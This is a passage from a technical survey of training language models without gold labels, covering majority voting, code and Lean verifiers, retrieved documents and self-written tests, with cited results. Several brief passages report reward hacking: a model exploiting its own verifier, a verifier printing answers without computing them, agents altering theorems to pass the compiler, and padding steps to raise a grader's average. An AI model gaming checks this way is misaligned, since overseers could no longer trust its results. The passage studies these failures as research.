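On MATH-500, a model's self-consistency correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.89 to 0.99), so the rule usually favours the model that is more likely to be right. But it also gives the most weight to a model that is confidently wrong. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer in 90% of its samples and the right answer in 5%, while two others each give the right answer in 50% and that wrong answer in 5%. With equal weights, the right answer wins by 35% to 33%. With self-consistency weights, the wrong answer wins with 61% of the weight that goes to these two answers.

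Yuan and colleagues trained on 700 problems for three passes. They compared the results with plain voting, in which each model drew 64 of its own samples for the vote and used 16 of them for the update.

| Model | Before training | Plain voting | Joint vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
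| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Vote of all four | 48.7 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

The figures are average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. The joint vote added less than one point per model on average, but unlike separate training, it also made the group's vote more accurate. With equal weights, the group's vote reached 49.6%, so the weighting contributed more than half of the 2.2-point gain. The runs lasted about 260 steps, too short to test whether a joint vote prevents the collapse that He and colleagues saw in longer runs.

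The method's theory assumes that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero. Yuan and colleagues justify this by noting that the models have different developers, architectures and datasets. But Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap heavily between models from different developers, so the assumption is wrong for at least part of the error. Adding more models doesn't average out the error they all share.

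### Whether joint training makes models alike

A joint vote rewards every model for giving the same answer, so it should make the models more alike. If two models have the same wrong majority answer to a problem, training strengthens it in both, and neither can correct the other. If they disagree at first, the joint label is correct more often than a single model's label, but training still removes the disagreement, so the second model gradually stops being an external anchor.

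Yuan and colleagues observed such a convergence and presented it as a benefit. In their one detailed example, separately trained models settled on different answers, while jointly trained models all settled on the correct one. They did not report how often jointly trained models settled on the same wrong answer.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained two models at once and gave each model the other's majority answer as its pseudo-label. In their analysis of a problem with two possible answers, both models eventually become certain of the right answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1, and of the wrong answer if the sum is below 1.

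Under plain voting, each model needs to start out right more than half the time. A model that is right 40% of the time falls short, but a partner that is right 70% of the time can bring it to the right answer. Pairing can also do harm, because a model that is right 55% of the time would have reached the right answer alone but ends up at the wrong one with a partner that is right 40% of the time. Pairing helps overall only if the first case is more common than the second.

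Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.9% over seven benchmarks with plain voting, 57.4% when paired with a smaller Qwen model, and 58.2% when paired with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was weaker than Qwen2.5-7B before training. This is encouraging for a developer whose model is stronger than all available partners, though the gap between the two pairings is small. When the paired models came from different families and one of them also saw rephrased problems, the method scored slightly higher than training with gold labels for all four models tested. Votes can't provide more accurate labels than an answer key, so some of that advantage must have another cause.

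Yang, Bian and colleagues also measured how often the two models' majority answers matched at the end of training. They matched on 79.8% of the problems for two copies of one model, 68.4% for models from different families, and 60.4% for different families with rephrased problems. The copies reached high agreement quickly, while unrelated models continued to disagree on more problems. Across 12 runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over plain voting (r = 0.88), though these runs covered only three designs, each tried on four models.

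Using models from different families therefore slows the convergence, at least over runs of this length. The agreement figures can't show whether the models came to share more errors, because two models that both improve will agree more often. It would be more useful to measure how often they give the same wrong answer, at intervals during training, on problems with gold labels. If that rate rises, the panel is becoming less useful as a check, even if its members are becoming more accurate.

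One way to avoid the convergence is to keep the second model fixed. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) does this without a vote. Its reward is the average log-probability that a separate, fixed verifier model assigns to the words of a response, so it also works for open-ended questions whose answers a program can't count. The verifier can't pick up new errors from the model being trained, but it will continue to reward any wrong answer to which it assigns a high probability. A fixed model also doesn't improve. When Yang, Bian and colleagues used a fixed Qwen2.5-3B to label problems for Qwen2.5-7B, the larger model averaged 55.8%, compared with 57.4% when the two trained together.

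## Execution and formal proof as verifiers

The rules of a Python interpreter or a proof checker stay the same throughout training, however popular an answer becomes. For this reason, He et al. consider computational checks one of the two most promising ways to scale training without gold labels. The other is to derive rewards from large collections of text.

Such checks are useful because confirming an answer is often much easier than finding it. An integral can be very hard to find, but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. A mathematician may need weeks to find a proof that a proof checker confirms in seconds.

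Problems usually come in ordinary language, so a model has to translate them into a program or a formal statement before they can be checked. This translation is the weak point, because if it misrepresents the problem, the computer will check the wrong thing.

### Votes weighted by running code

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) added a Python check to the voting method of Zuo and colleagues and named the result T3RL. The model in training writes 64 samples for a problem, as before. The verifier is a small second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which reads the problem and one complete sample. Its instructions are to recompute the answer from the problem itself if possible, without assuming that the sample's reasoning is correct, and to use the sample only as a hint about the method. It then writes a short Python program, which an interpreter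 runs. The sample passes if the program's printed result matches the sample's final answer.

In the earlier question of how many whole numbers lie between 1 and 20, the intended count excludes both ends. A program that counts the numbers greater than 1 and less than 20 prints 18, so samples with the answer 18 pass and those with 20 fail. But if the verifier makes the same mistake as the model, it will write a program that includes both ends and prints 20, so the wrong majority answer will pass.

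A sample that passes counts as ω votes, and any other sample counts as one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as under plain voting. If an answer has n samples and a fraction q of them pass, its total is

n·(1 + (ω − 1)·q)

A weight of 5 worked best on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Suppose a false majority has 55% of the samples and the right answer has 35%. If no wrong sample passes, the right answer wins once about 14% of its samples pass. If 20% of the false majority's samples pass, the right answer needs 46%. If more than 55% of them pass, the right answer loses even when all its samples pass.

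Liao and colleagues found that the verifier correctly classified 73% to 75% of samples from three models. But it passed only 41% to 59% of the right samples, and fewer than 40% of the samples it passed were right. These figures imply that it passed about a fifth of the wrong samples. If it passed 50% of right samples and 20% of wrong ones, the right answer in the example would win narrowly, by 1.05 to 0.99. But 20% is an average over all kinds of mistakes. When a problem's wording makes a particular mistake likely, the verifier will probably make that mistake more than 20% of the time.

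The check changed the pseudo-label on 5.4% of AIME 2024 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems. These rates are only an upper limit on how often it overturned a false majority, because some changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. The net effect on the vote seems to be small. Without any training, and with 16 samples per problem, the weighted vote scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary majority. This is a gain of half a problem out of 30, even though the ordinary majority was wrong about 80% of the time. The check added 2.1 points on AMC and 0.5 on MATH-500.

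One likely reason is that running code is best at catching slips in arithmetic, and those scattered errors usually lose the vote anyway.

The gains were larger after training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024 with T3RL and 15.8% with plain voting. Over five models and three benchmarks, T3RL won all 15 comparisons, with an average gain per model of 1.5 to 2.9 points. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 were:

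| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain voting | 95.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 47.0 |
| T3RL | 95.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 49.0 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain grows with difficulty, from 0.2% to 4.3%. In percentage points, it stops growing after level 3.

Only part of the improvement comes from running code. When the verifier model judged each sample without Python, the AIME score was already 18.3%, about halfway between plain voting and the full method. The rest of the improvement comes from a second model's judgment, which has the same limits as any second model's.

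The trained model can also write the checking code itself. This worked almost as well as the separate verifier for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2024, the Llama model scored 16.9% this way, compared with 17.1% with the separate verifier and 13.3% with plain voting. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the gain disappeared, and the score was 16.7%.

Training with a verifier that is too weak can give worse results than plain voting. When Liao and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier to train a model of the same size, the average score fell from 15.7% with plain voting to 14.3%. The verifier often copied the sample's answer into a print command without computing anything, so the sample passed automatically. Counting only the samples that passed was also less reliable than giving them extra votes, because the verifier rejects so many correct ones.

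T3RL did best on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated solutions into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver checked whether the constraints were consistent. A small Qwen model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training with plain voting and 78.5% after training with T3RL. Each sentence in such a puzzle translates almost mechanically into logic, which leaves little room for misreading.

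### A proof as the condition for a reward

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the majority answer only if a formal proof supports it. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

The model in training writes eight samples, and the vote proposes the most common answer. Three larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, then prepare the check:

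1. A translator turns the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, in up to eight versions.
2. A consistency checker compares these versions with the original problem and selects one.
3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and the Lean kernel accepts or rejects each attempt.

If an attempt succeeds, samples with the proposed answer get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

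An answer may be right even if every attempt fails, because the translation may be wrong or the prover may have missed a proof. The system confirmed about 30% of the right answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16.

Training still needs some reward for problems without a proof. Rewarding the majority answer would reinforce it even when it is wrong, and giving every sample zero would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues use a fallback called ResZero (residual-zero), which sets the majority answer aside and rewards the other answers according to how common each is within that group.

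Let α be the majority's share of the samples. For a minority sample i, let z_i be the fraction of the other minority samples that give the same answer, and let ū be the average of z_i over the minority. With a small constant c, set to 0.01, the rewards are

minority sample: α·(z_i − ū) + c·α²

majority sample: −c·α + c·α²

The rewards in a group always add up to zero. In the earlier group of 20, 11 samples give the false majority answer, 7 are right and 2 are stray mistakes, so α is 0.55. Each right sample agrees with 6 of the 8 other minority samples, so its z is 0.75, while a stray mistake has a z of 0. The rewards are about +0.095 for the right samples, −0.318 for the stray mistakes and −0.002 for the false majority. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.82, −2.76 and −0.02.

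ResZero therefore hardly penalises the false majority in this group. It favours the strongest minority answer mainly at the expense of the stray ones. It penalises the majority more heavily if the minority agrees on a single answer. With 11 samples for one answer and 9 for another, the rewards are all tiny, but the division enlarges them, and the majority gets an advantage of −0.90.

The strongest minority answer is often wrong too. In roughly 80% of the groups with a wrong majority, none of the eight samples was right, so ResZero had no right answer to reward. When the majority is right but the prover finds no proof, ResZero rewards the most common wrong answer. A failed translation can therefore push the model towards a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues describe a failed translation as a conservative error because it can't produce a false proof, but that description would fit only if the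 reward were zero.

### Results of the proof requirement

Chen and colleagues trained three models for six passes through 7,500 MATH problems. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general tasks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain voting | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| A 72B model judges each sample | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
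| A 72B model supplies the labels | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Proof, otherwise zero | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Proof, otherwise the majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Gold labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The full method matches gold labels and beats plain voting on all three models. Labels from a 72B model, produced without any proofs, do nearly as well on the two smaller models.

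One row casts doubt on how much these differences mean. In this version, the majority answer earns the reward with or without a proof, so under the formula the reward is the same as in plain voting. Yet it scored 4.4 points below plain voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 7.3 points below it on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement of unverified majorities, but plain voting reinforces them just as much. Unless their code differs from their formula, the gap shows how much two runs of the same method can differ, perhaps because one collapsed earlier. JURY-RL's lead over plain voting is smaller than either gap, at 0.9 to 2.8 points.

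The training curves are better evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the test problems, its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose slightly under plain voting and then fell below its starting point, but kept rising over 400 steps under JURY-RL. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 49.8% over five mathematics benchmarks with JURY-RL and 46.2% with plain voting. JURY-RL also kept the model's answers varied, whereas under plain voting they soon converged on one answer per problem.

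The share of proposals that the Lean system proved rose from 53.0% to 70.7% during training. Of the answers it approved, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for the 72B judge. However, the judge approved 96.1% of right answers, compared with 88.0% for the Lean system. On new problems, verification could add 200 seconds to the 100 seconds of training in each step, but the system stores its verdicts, so verification takes less time as answers repeat.

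About one approved answer in six was therefore wrong, even though the kernel accepts no false proofs. Chen and colleagues trace these errors mainly to the translator and the consistency checker. At the start of training, 50.9% of the majority answers were right, and the precision figure implies that the system approved wrong answers on about 8% of the problems, or one in six of the wrong majority answers. At the end, 67.9% were right. If precision stayed the same, as the curves suggest, the system approved wrong answers on about 11% of the problems, or a third of the wrong majority answers that remained. Training would then have removed many of the wrong majority answers that the proof requirement could block, but not those it let through.

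### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He et al. tested a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given 3, 7 and 8 and the target 29, one solution is 3 × 7 + 8. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and held out 1,000 for validation.

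The model wrote an expression and then judged it under a separate prompt. The more detailed of two prompts asked the model to check, without looking for a new solution, that the expression was valid, used only the given numbers and ordinary operators, used each number exactly once and equalled the target. The model's own true-or-false verdict set the reward. An exact scoring program measured true accuracy and supplied the rewards only in a comparison run.

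Both models reached higher validation accuracy this way than with a reward for confidence. The share of correct rewards fell at about step 200, as the model began to exploit its own verifier. The share then recovered and stayed above 50%, and true accuracy rose throughout. The recovery is encouraging because plain voting has no comparable way to recover from a false majority. But 50% is low for checking short sums, which a calculator can do without error.

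The prompt also mattered. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of the two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, rising from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. An interpreter would not be sensitive to the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that self-verification beats majority voting, because He and colleagues compared it with an entropy-based reward, which had failed faster than majority voting in their other tests.

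### Mistakes in the translation to Lean

Lean can show that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it means the same as the original problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured the difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean's error messages, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed mistranslations in 54 cases, or 27% of the statements that Lean had accepted.

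An agent can satisfy the compiler by changing the theorem, and error messages contributed to this problem. They accounted for most of the increase in valid Lean, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional valid translations.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. Acting as judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had produced itself without tools. It rejected 54 valid translations by the two newer models, and a review found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 graded some of its own work in that review, but the rise from 21% to 83% doesn't depend on the review. With translators of this quality, a system like JURY-RL would probably approve far fewer wrong answers. Its present consistency checker is a weaker safeguard, since 12% to 20% of the translations it approved on three test sets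 were unfaithful.

An average error rate can also understate the danger, because translators make more mistakes on incorrect claims. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices no longer had matching dimensions. The Lean version would not compile with the error, so the loop that repaired compiler errors silently corrected the student's error too.

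In consensus training, a repair of this kind would turn a false majority answer into a true statement, which Lean would then prove. Such repairs are probably less common with contest answers than with proof steps, because a statement with a wrong number still compiles.

A faulty translation can also be too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, including a wrong answer. Automatic tools catch some of these cases, but according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), detecting many defects in Lean benchmarks still requires an understanding of meaning that current tools lack.

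### Tests written by the model they check

The usual check on a program is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on some input and compares the output with an expected one. The computer makes this comparison without error, but a person or a model has to supply the expected output. If the model that writes the program also writes the tests, it can build the same misreading of the task into both, so that the wrong program passes and a correct one fails.

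*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of such tests. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, 69.1% of the tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct agreed with a reference solution, so nearly a third would have failed a correct program. Most tests were also too easy. When Fan and colleagues introduced small bugs into the correct programs, a test caught only 14.6% of the faulty versions on average.

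Rewarding programs for passing these tests lowered the model's average score on four programming benchmarks from 34.7% to 31.1% when the tests stayed fixed, and to 32.9% when the model wrote new ones during training. Two other models also scored lower under both schemes, though one barely changed.

Training the model to write tests as well as programs gave better results. In this version, the model writes eight programs and eight tests for each task, and the trainer runs every program against every test. A selection rule then picks a group of programs and tests that agree with one another. Programs in the group earn a reward. Tests earn a reward for accepting a program from the group and for catching bugs deliberately added to it.

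With the best selection rule, the programming score rose to 39.8%, and the average test on MBPP caught 36.5% of the deliberate bugs. The tests had become much stricter but no more accurate. The share that agreed with the reference solution hardly changed, at 69.6%, and on LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, it fell from 84.4% to 75.2%.

This is to be expected, because the reward credits a test for agreeing with the programs that the selection rule selects, and the rule selects those programs because they agree with the tests. Nothing in this loop compares the model's interpretation of the task with the intended one. Fan and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs in the selected group could rise during training, because the rule suited the model at the start but not later. They corrected this with ten labeled tasks. All their runs lasted 150 steps, so the long-term effect of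 a shared misinterpretation remains unclear.

A separate tester looks more promising. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a 4B model's tests as the reward for the much larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct produced gains comparable to those from gold labels. Comparing the outputs of programs by different models is another option, but this is again a vote, and it can select a wrong output when the models share an error.

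A failed test can be hard to interpret even when some solutions are already accepted as correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that some sets of generated tests caught wrong programs while rejecting almost no correct ones. Others ran so slowly that correct programs timed out, or used invalid inputs. In the hardest cases, the tests rejected most of the accepted solutions, so either the tests were wrong or many accepted solutions shared the same bug.

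### Questions without a computable answer

Even in mathematics, where computed checks work best, they cover a smaller share of difficult problems. JURY-RL's translator produced valid Lean for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection for formal mathematics, but for only 74.2% of problems from the Putnam university contest and 66.7% of those from AIME 2025. So the checks are most often missing for the hard problems that consensus training is meant for.

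In the sciences, the hard part is often deciding what to calculate. All four models in Liu's panel gave an enthalpy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A Python program based on the same reading of the question would have confirmed the models' number.

Much other work can't be checked by running a program. No program can decide whether an essay is persuasive, whether a summary leaves out something important or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. A forecast has a definite answer, but only after the event. Questions about what a statute says or who held an office in a given year have definite answers now, but a program would have to look them up rather than calculate them.

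## Retrieved documents as evidence

Documents may serve as an anchor for factual questions that no program can compute, because a model can look up a statute or an office-holder in a text that somebody else wrote. They seem well suited to subjects such as Colombian law, where Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms models cited from memory were correct.

Suppose a country has shortened the deadline for a certain kind of lawsuit from ten years to five. The model was trained on many pages from before the change, so it answers "ten" on 55% of its samples, "five" on 35% and something else on 10%. More samples won't help, but the text of the current statute might. The trainer can show the statute to the model before it answers, give the statute to a grader that scores the answers, or train the model to predict the statute's text.

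### Passages shown before the answer

If the model reads the statute first, the reward works as in plain voting, so the statute affects training only by changing the votes. If reading it raises the share of samples answering "five" to 80%, "five" becomes the pseudo-label, and one full update with β = 1 raises that share to 92%.

If the statute stays in the prompt during the update, the model mainly gets better at answering when it can see the statute. If the trainer keeps the label but removes the statute, the update raises the model's chance of answering "five" from 35% to 59% when it answers from memory, as a gold label would.

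*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a related method, which rewards a system that answers from retrieved passages for giving similar answers to different wordings of a question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a judge model accepted 59.0% of the answers after this training, compared with 52.0% after training with reference answers. But the reference-answer run used a crude reward for word overlap with the reference, and it scored much higher on another measure of overlap (37.4 against 23.5). So the result is weak evidence that agreement can replace correct answers in training.

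### Voting on a claim after reading a document

*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) combines gold labels with votes from the model itself, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model breaks a claim into smaller questions, answers each from a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. It generates eight samples per claim, all from the same document.

For claims with a gold label, the score is the sum of seven rewards. They cover the format, the verdict, the number of questions, their variety, whether each question was necessary, the quality of each question and answer, and whether the answers together lead a judge model to the right verdict (coverage).

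For unlabeled claims, the trainer drops the reward for the right verdict. The coverage reward is based on agreement with the majority verdict of the eight samples. A question counts as necessary if removing its answer changes the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. The other four rewards stay the same.

The document still constrains the reward on these claims. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each question can be answered from the document and whether the answer contradicts the document or adds anything to it. For a claim that credits George Orwell with a Nobel Prize, this check can catch an answer that invents an award. But the vote supplies the label for the overall verdict, so when samples draw the same wrong conclusion from accurate answers, training will reinforce it.

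Roy Dipta and colleagues trained on 5,464 claims and varied the share that had gold labels. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on refuted claims. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Nine familiar benchmarks | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, verdict only | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 |
| None, with reasoning | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 |
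| 10% labeled | 84.6 | 60.6 | 78.7 |
| 30% labeled | 86.0 | 58.1 | 75.8 |
| 50% labeled | 84.9 | 54.3 | 75.7 |
| 70% labeled | 86.2 | 54.4 | 76.3 |
| 100% labeled | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |

Roy Dipta and colleagues emphasise that the model loses only 1.7 points on the familiar benchmarks when 90% of the labels are missing, but that is about two-thirds of what training with all the labels added. The untrained model scored 83.7%, and training raised that by 2.6 points with all the labels and by 0.9 with 10% of them. The sweep includes no run without labels and no run on the labeled tenth alone, so it can't show how much of the 0.9 came from the votes.

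The dip on CoverBench, which tests claims against long documents, is odd. Roy Dipta and colleagues suggest that the labeled and unlabeled rewards interfere with each other when neither dominates. They may be right, but they ran each setting only once.

Roy Dipta and colleagues also used labels to filter the claims they treated as unlabeled. Before training, they scored every claim with an existing fact-checking model and dropped those for which it gave the correct verdict a probability above 80% or below 30%. The lower limit removes mislabeled claims, but it also removes claims on which the model was confidently wrong, and those seem especially likely to produce false majorities. Someone training on claims that have no labels couldn't apply this filter.

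A false majority does more harm when there are only two verdicts, because all the wrong samples agree and every sample receives the opposite of the reward it deserves. To test the effect of the number of possible answers, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained on the same contest problems with free answers and with four options. Under plain voting, accuracy rose steadily with free answers but rose and then collapsed with four options. With free answers, the share of correct rewards exceeded the share of correct pseudo-labels by 24.6 percentage points, because scattered mistakes correctly earned zero even when the pseudo-label was wrong. With four options, the gap was 0.1 points. Fact-checking often means choosing between a few options, so it lacks much of the protection that scattered mistakes give voting in mathematics.

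### Passages given to a grader

A grader can use documents to reject an answer no matter how many samples agree on it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages for each response. Qwen3-32B then checked the response against those passages and gave a reward of 0 if it found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

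In the earlier group of 20 samples, let the 11 for the false majority say "ten" and the 7 right ones say "five", with 2 stray mistakes. GRPO would give these advantages:

| What the passages contradict | "Ten" | "Five" | Stray mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every wrong answer | −0.73 | +1.36 | −0.73 |
| Only the stray mistakes | +0.33 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every answer except "ten" | +0.90 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

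The first row has the same effect as a gold label. If the passages don't mention the deadline, every sample earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is safer than plain voting. But if the search finds only the old statute, as in the last row, the effect is the same as training on the false majority.

Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. On short questions where the model could say "I don't know", the rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The model abstained more, but its accuracy stayed about the same when it had to guess, so it had mostly learned which answers to withhold rather than what the right answers were. This is useful to users, but it doesn't correct a majority answer that is wrong.

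The choice of pages may also bring in errors from another model. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched for pages using a response to each prompt that an OpenAI model had already written. If the answer in that response was "ten", the search would probably favour pages with the same answer. Their experiments compared the reward with supervised training, preference training and other graders, but not with majority voting.

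Checking responses against retrieved documents can also be slow. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a standard method that checks each claim against search results can take several minutes per response, and consensus training may need 64 responses per problem. Chen, Asai and colleagues save time by checking the whole response at once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist of facts and a reward model prepared in advance. But it bases the reward on verified facts that the original model could already state, so it seems less suited to correcting facts the model gets wrong.

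Fan, Pu and colleagues compared a grader with majority voting on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Their grader, Med-PRM, scores each step of a solution, and the lowest score becomes the reward. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% before training, 67.1% with majority voting and 74.0% with the grader.

It's unclear how much of this gain comes from the retrieved documents. The paper describes Med-PRM as grounded in retrieved medical guidelines and literature, but in the paper's formula the score depends only on the question and the steps so far. A second model with medical training might have produced much of the gain without any retrieved text. A run with the same grader and no retrieved text in its training or prompts would help settle this.

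The model could also exploit the grader. When the reward was the average step score instead of the lowest, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. A model can raise its average score by adding easy steps around a bad one.

### Text as the target

Unlabeled text can also provide the correct answers for training. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, hide a sentence from a document and ask the model to reason about what the hidden sentence says. In one version the model sees only the text before the gap, and in the other it also sees the next sentence. A grader model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the original text, and 0 otherwise. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, use a smaller target, the next token.

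This reward doesn't depend on votes, and its target stays the same as the model changes. But it measures agreement with the page rather than truth. The model would be rewarded for answering "ten" if the page was written before the law changed, and it gets no reward for a sensible continuation that the writer didn't choose.

Qwen3-4B-Base first went through a short phase of supervised training. Training it to predict sentences then raised its score on GPQA's hardest subset from 31.3% to 39.4% and on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2%. The mathematical training data also included selected questions with answers, so the AIME gain can't be attributed to raw text alone. Li and colleagues compared the results with the model before sentence prediction and with gold-label training, but not with majority voting.

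*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison with votes. One model plays two roles. As the challenger, it reads a document, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. As the reasoner, it tries to answer without seeing the document and earns a reward for matching the challenger's answer. From a passage about the solar system, an early challenger wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, while a later one wrote a question that required working out the distance to a star from the geometry of an eclipse.

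Liu, Jin and colleagues trained four small models with a method that uses documents. The models scored 2.4 to 5.4 points higher on average than with R-Zero, in which the model writes questions without documents and uses the majority answer to each as its pseudo-label. The researchers report that the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% over repeated rounds. When they removed the documents from their own method, the score of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 43.9% to 40.7%.

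These results support using documents, but the documents changed both the questions and the answers. A cleaner test would keep the same questions and replace only the answers with majority votes.

The challenger can also misread the document. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the reasoner's attempts match its answer, so a misreading that both roles share and that appears in half the attempts earns almost the maximum. A misreading that no attempt matches earns about 4% of the maximum.

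More text doesn't always help, either. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on the same 11 physics textbooks. One method, Bonito, turned the passages into ordinary training examples, while plain voting used the exercises without answers. Given eight attempts at each part of a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3-8B solved 56.4% of the parts at least once before training, 58.6% after plain voting and 35.0% after Bonito. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Bonito gained three points. Bonito doesn't use rewards for predicting text, so its failure on Qwen3-8B is weak evidence about the method of Li and colleagues, but it shows that material from good textbooks can make a model worse.

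### One source behind every vote

When all samples read the same passage, a bad passage can mislead them all. Suppose a search finds a good passage for 80% of yes-or-no questions and a misleading one for the rest. Each sample is right 90% of the time after a good passage and 20% after a misleading one, or 76% overall. A majority vote over many samples is then right on about 80% of the questions, because most samples almost always give the answer the passage supports. Adding more samples can't raise the accuracy above 80%.

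By the earlier formula for correlated votes, the shared page creates an error correlation of 0.43, so eight samples count as about two independent votes. If each sample read its own page, and the pages misled independently of one another, a large vote would almost always be right, even with the same 76% accuracy per sample.

Real pages are less independent than that, because websites copy one another and different search programs often return the same popular page. The model may also have learned "ten" from the same pages the search returns, in which case its memory and the document share an origin.

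*Revisiting RAG Ensemble* (2025) combined the output of several retrieval systems and found this effective across a range of settings, but its evidence is about answering questions rather than training on the combined answer. To test whether separate sources help consensus training, one could train two copies of a model on the same questions, giving all samples the same passage in one run and passages from different sources in the other, and then compare the number of false majorities. DecomposeRL doesn't provide this comparison, because each claim came with a suitable document that every sample read.

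Even a correct passage helps only if the model reads it correctly. If the statute counts five years from the day the victim discovered the damage, a model that counts from the day of the accident may make the same mistake in every sample. Manrique and colleagues cite a test of commercial legal research tools in which the tools answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly despite retrieving documents. This is also evidence about answering questions, and it doesn't separate bad retrieval from bad reading.

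Consensus training may also make a model less likely to learn from documents. *SSRL* (2025) studies models that act as their own search engine, writing the search results from memory. After training this way on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 3.9% on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, but 1.4% when real search results replaced its own. Both scores are too low for the difference alone to mean much. But the trained models also tended to pick a candidate answer first and then try to verify it, rather than search step by step from the question. In the lawsuit example, such a model would search for confirmation of "ten" and find it in the old pages.

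## A small set of correct labels

Gold labels are the most direct anchor and often the most expensive. A trainer who can afford them for a tenth of the problems can correct the votes on that tenth. Semi-supervised training, which combines labeled and unlabeled problems, is meant to use the same labels to improve training on the rest as well.

The simplest method trains on labeled and unlabeled problems together, rewarding agreement with the gold label where one exists and with the majority answer everywhere else. More elaborate methods use the labeled problems to judge which pseudo-labels to trust, and train only on those. A trainer who hasn't collected the labels yet can also choose which problems to label.

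### Mixing labeled and unlabeled problems

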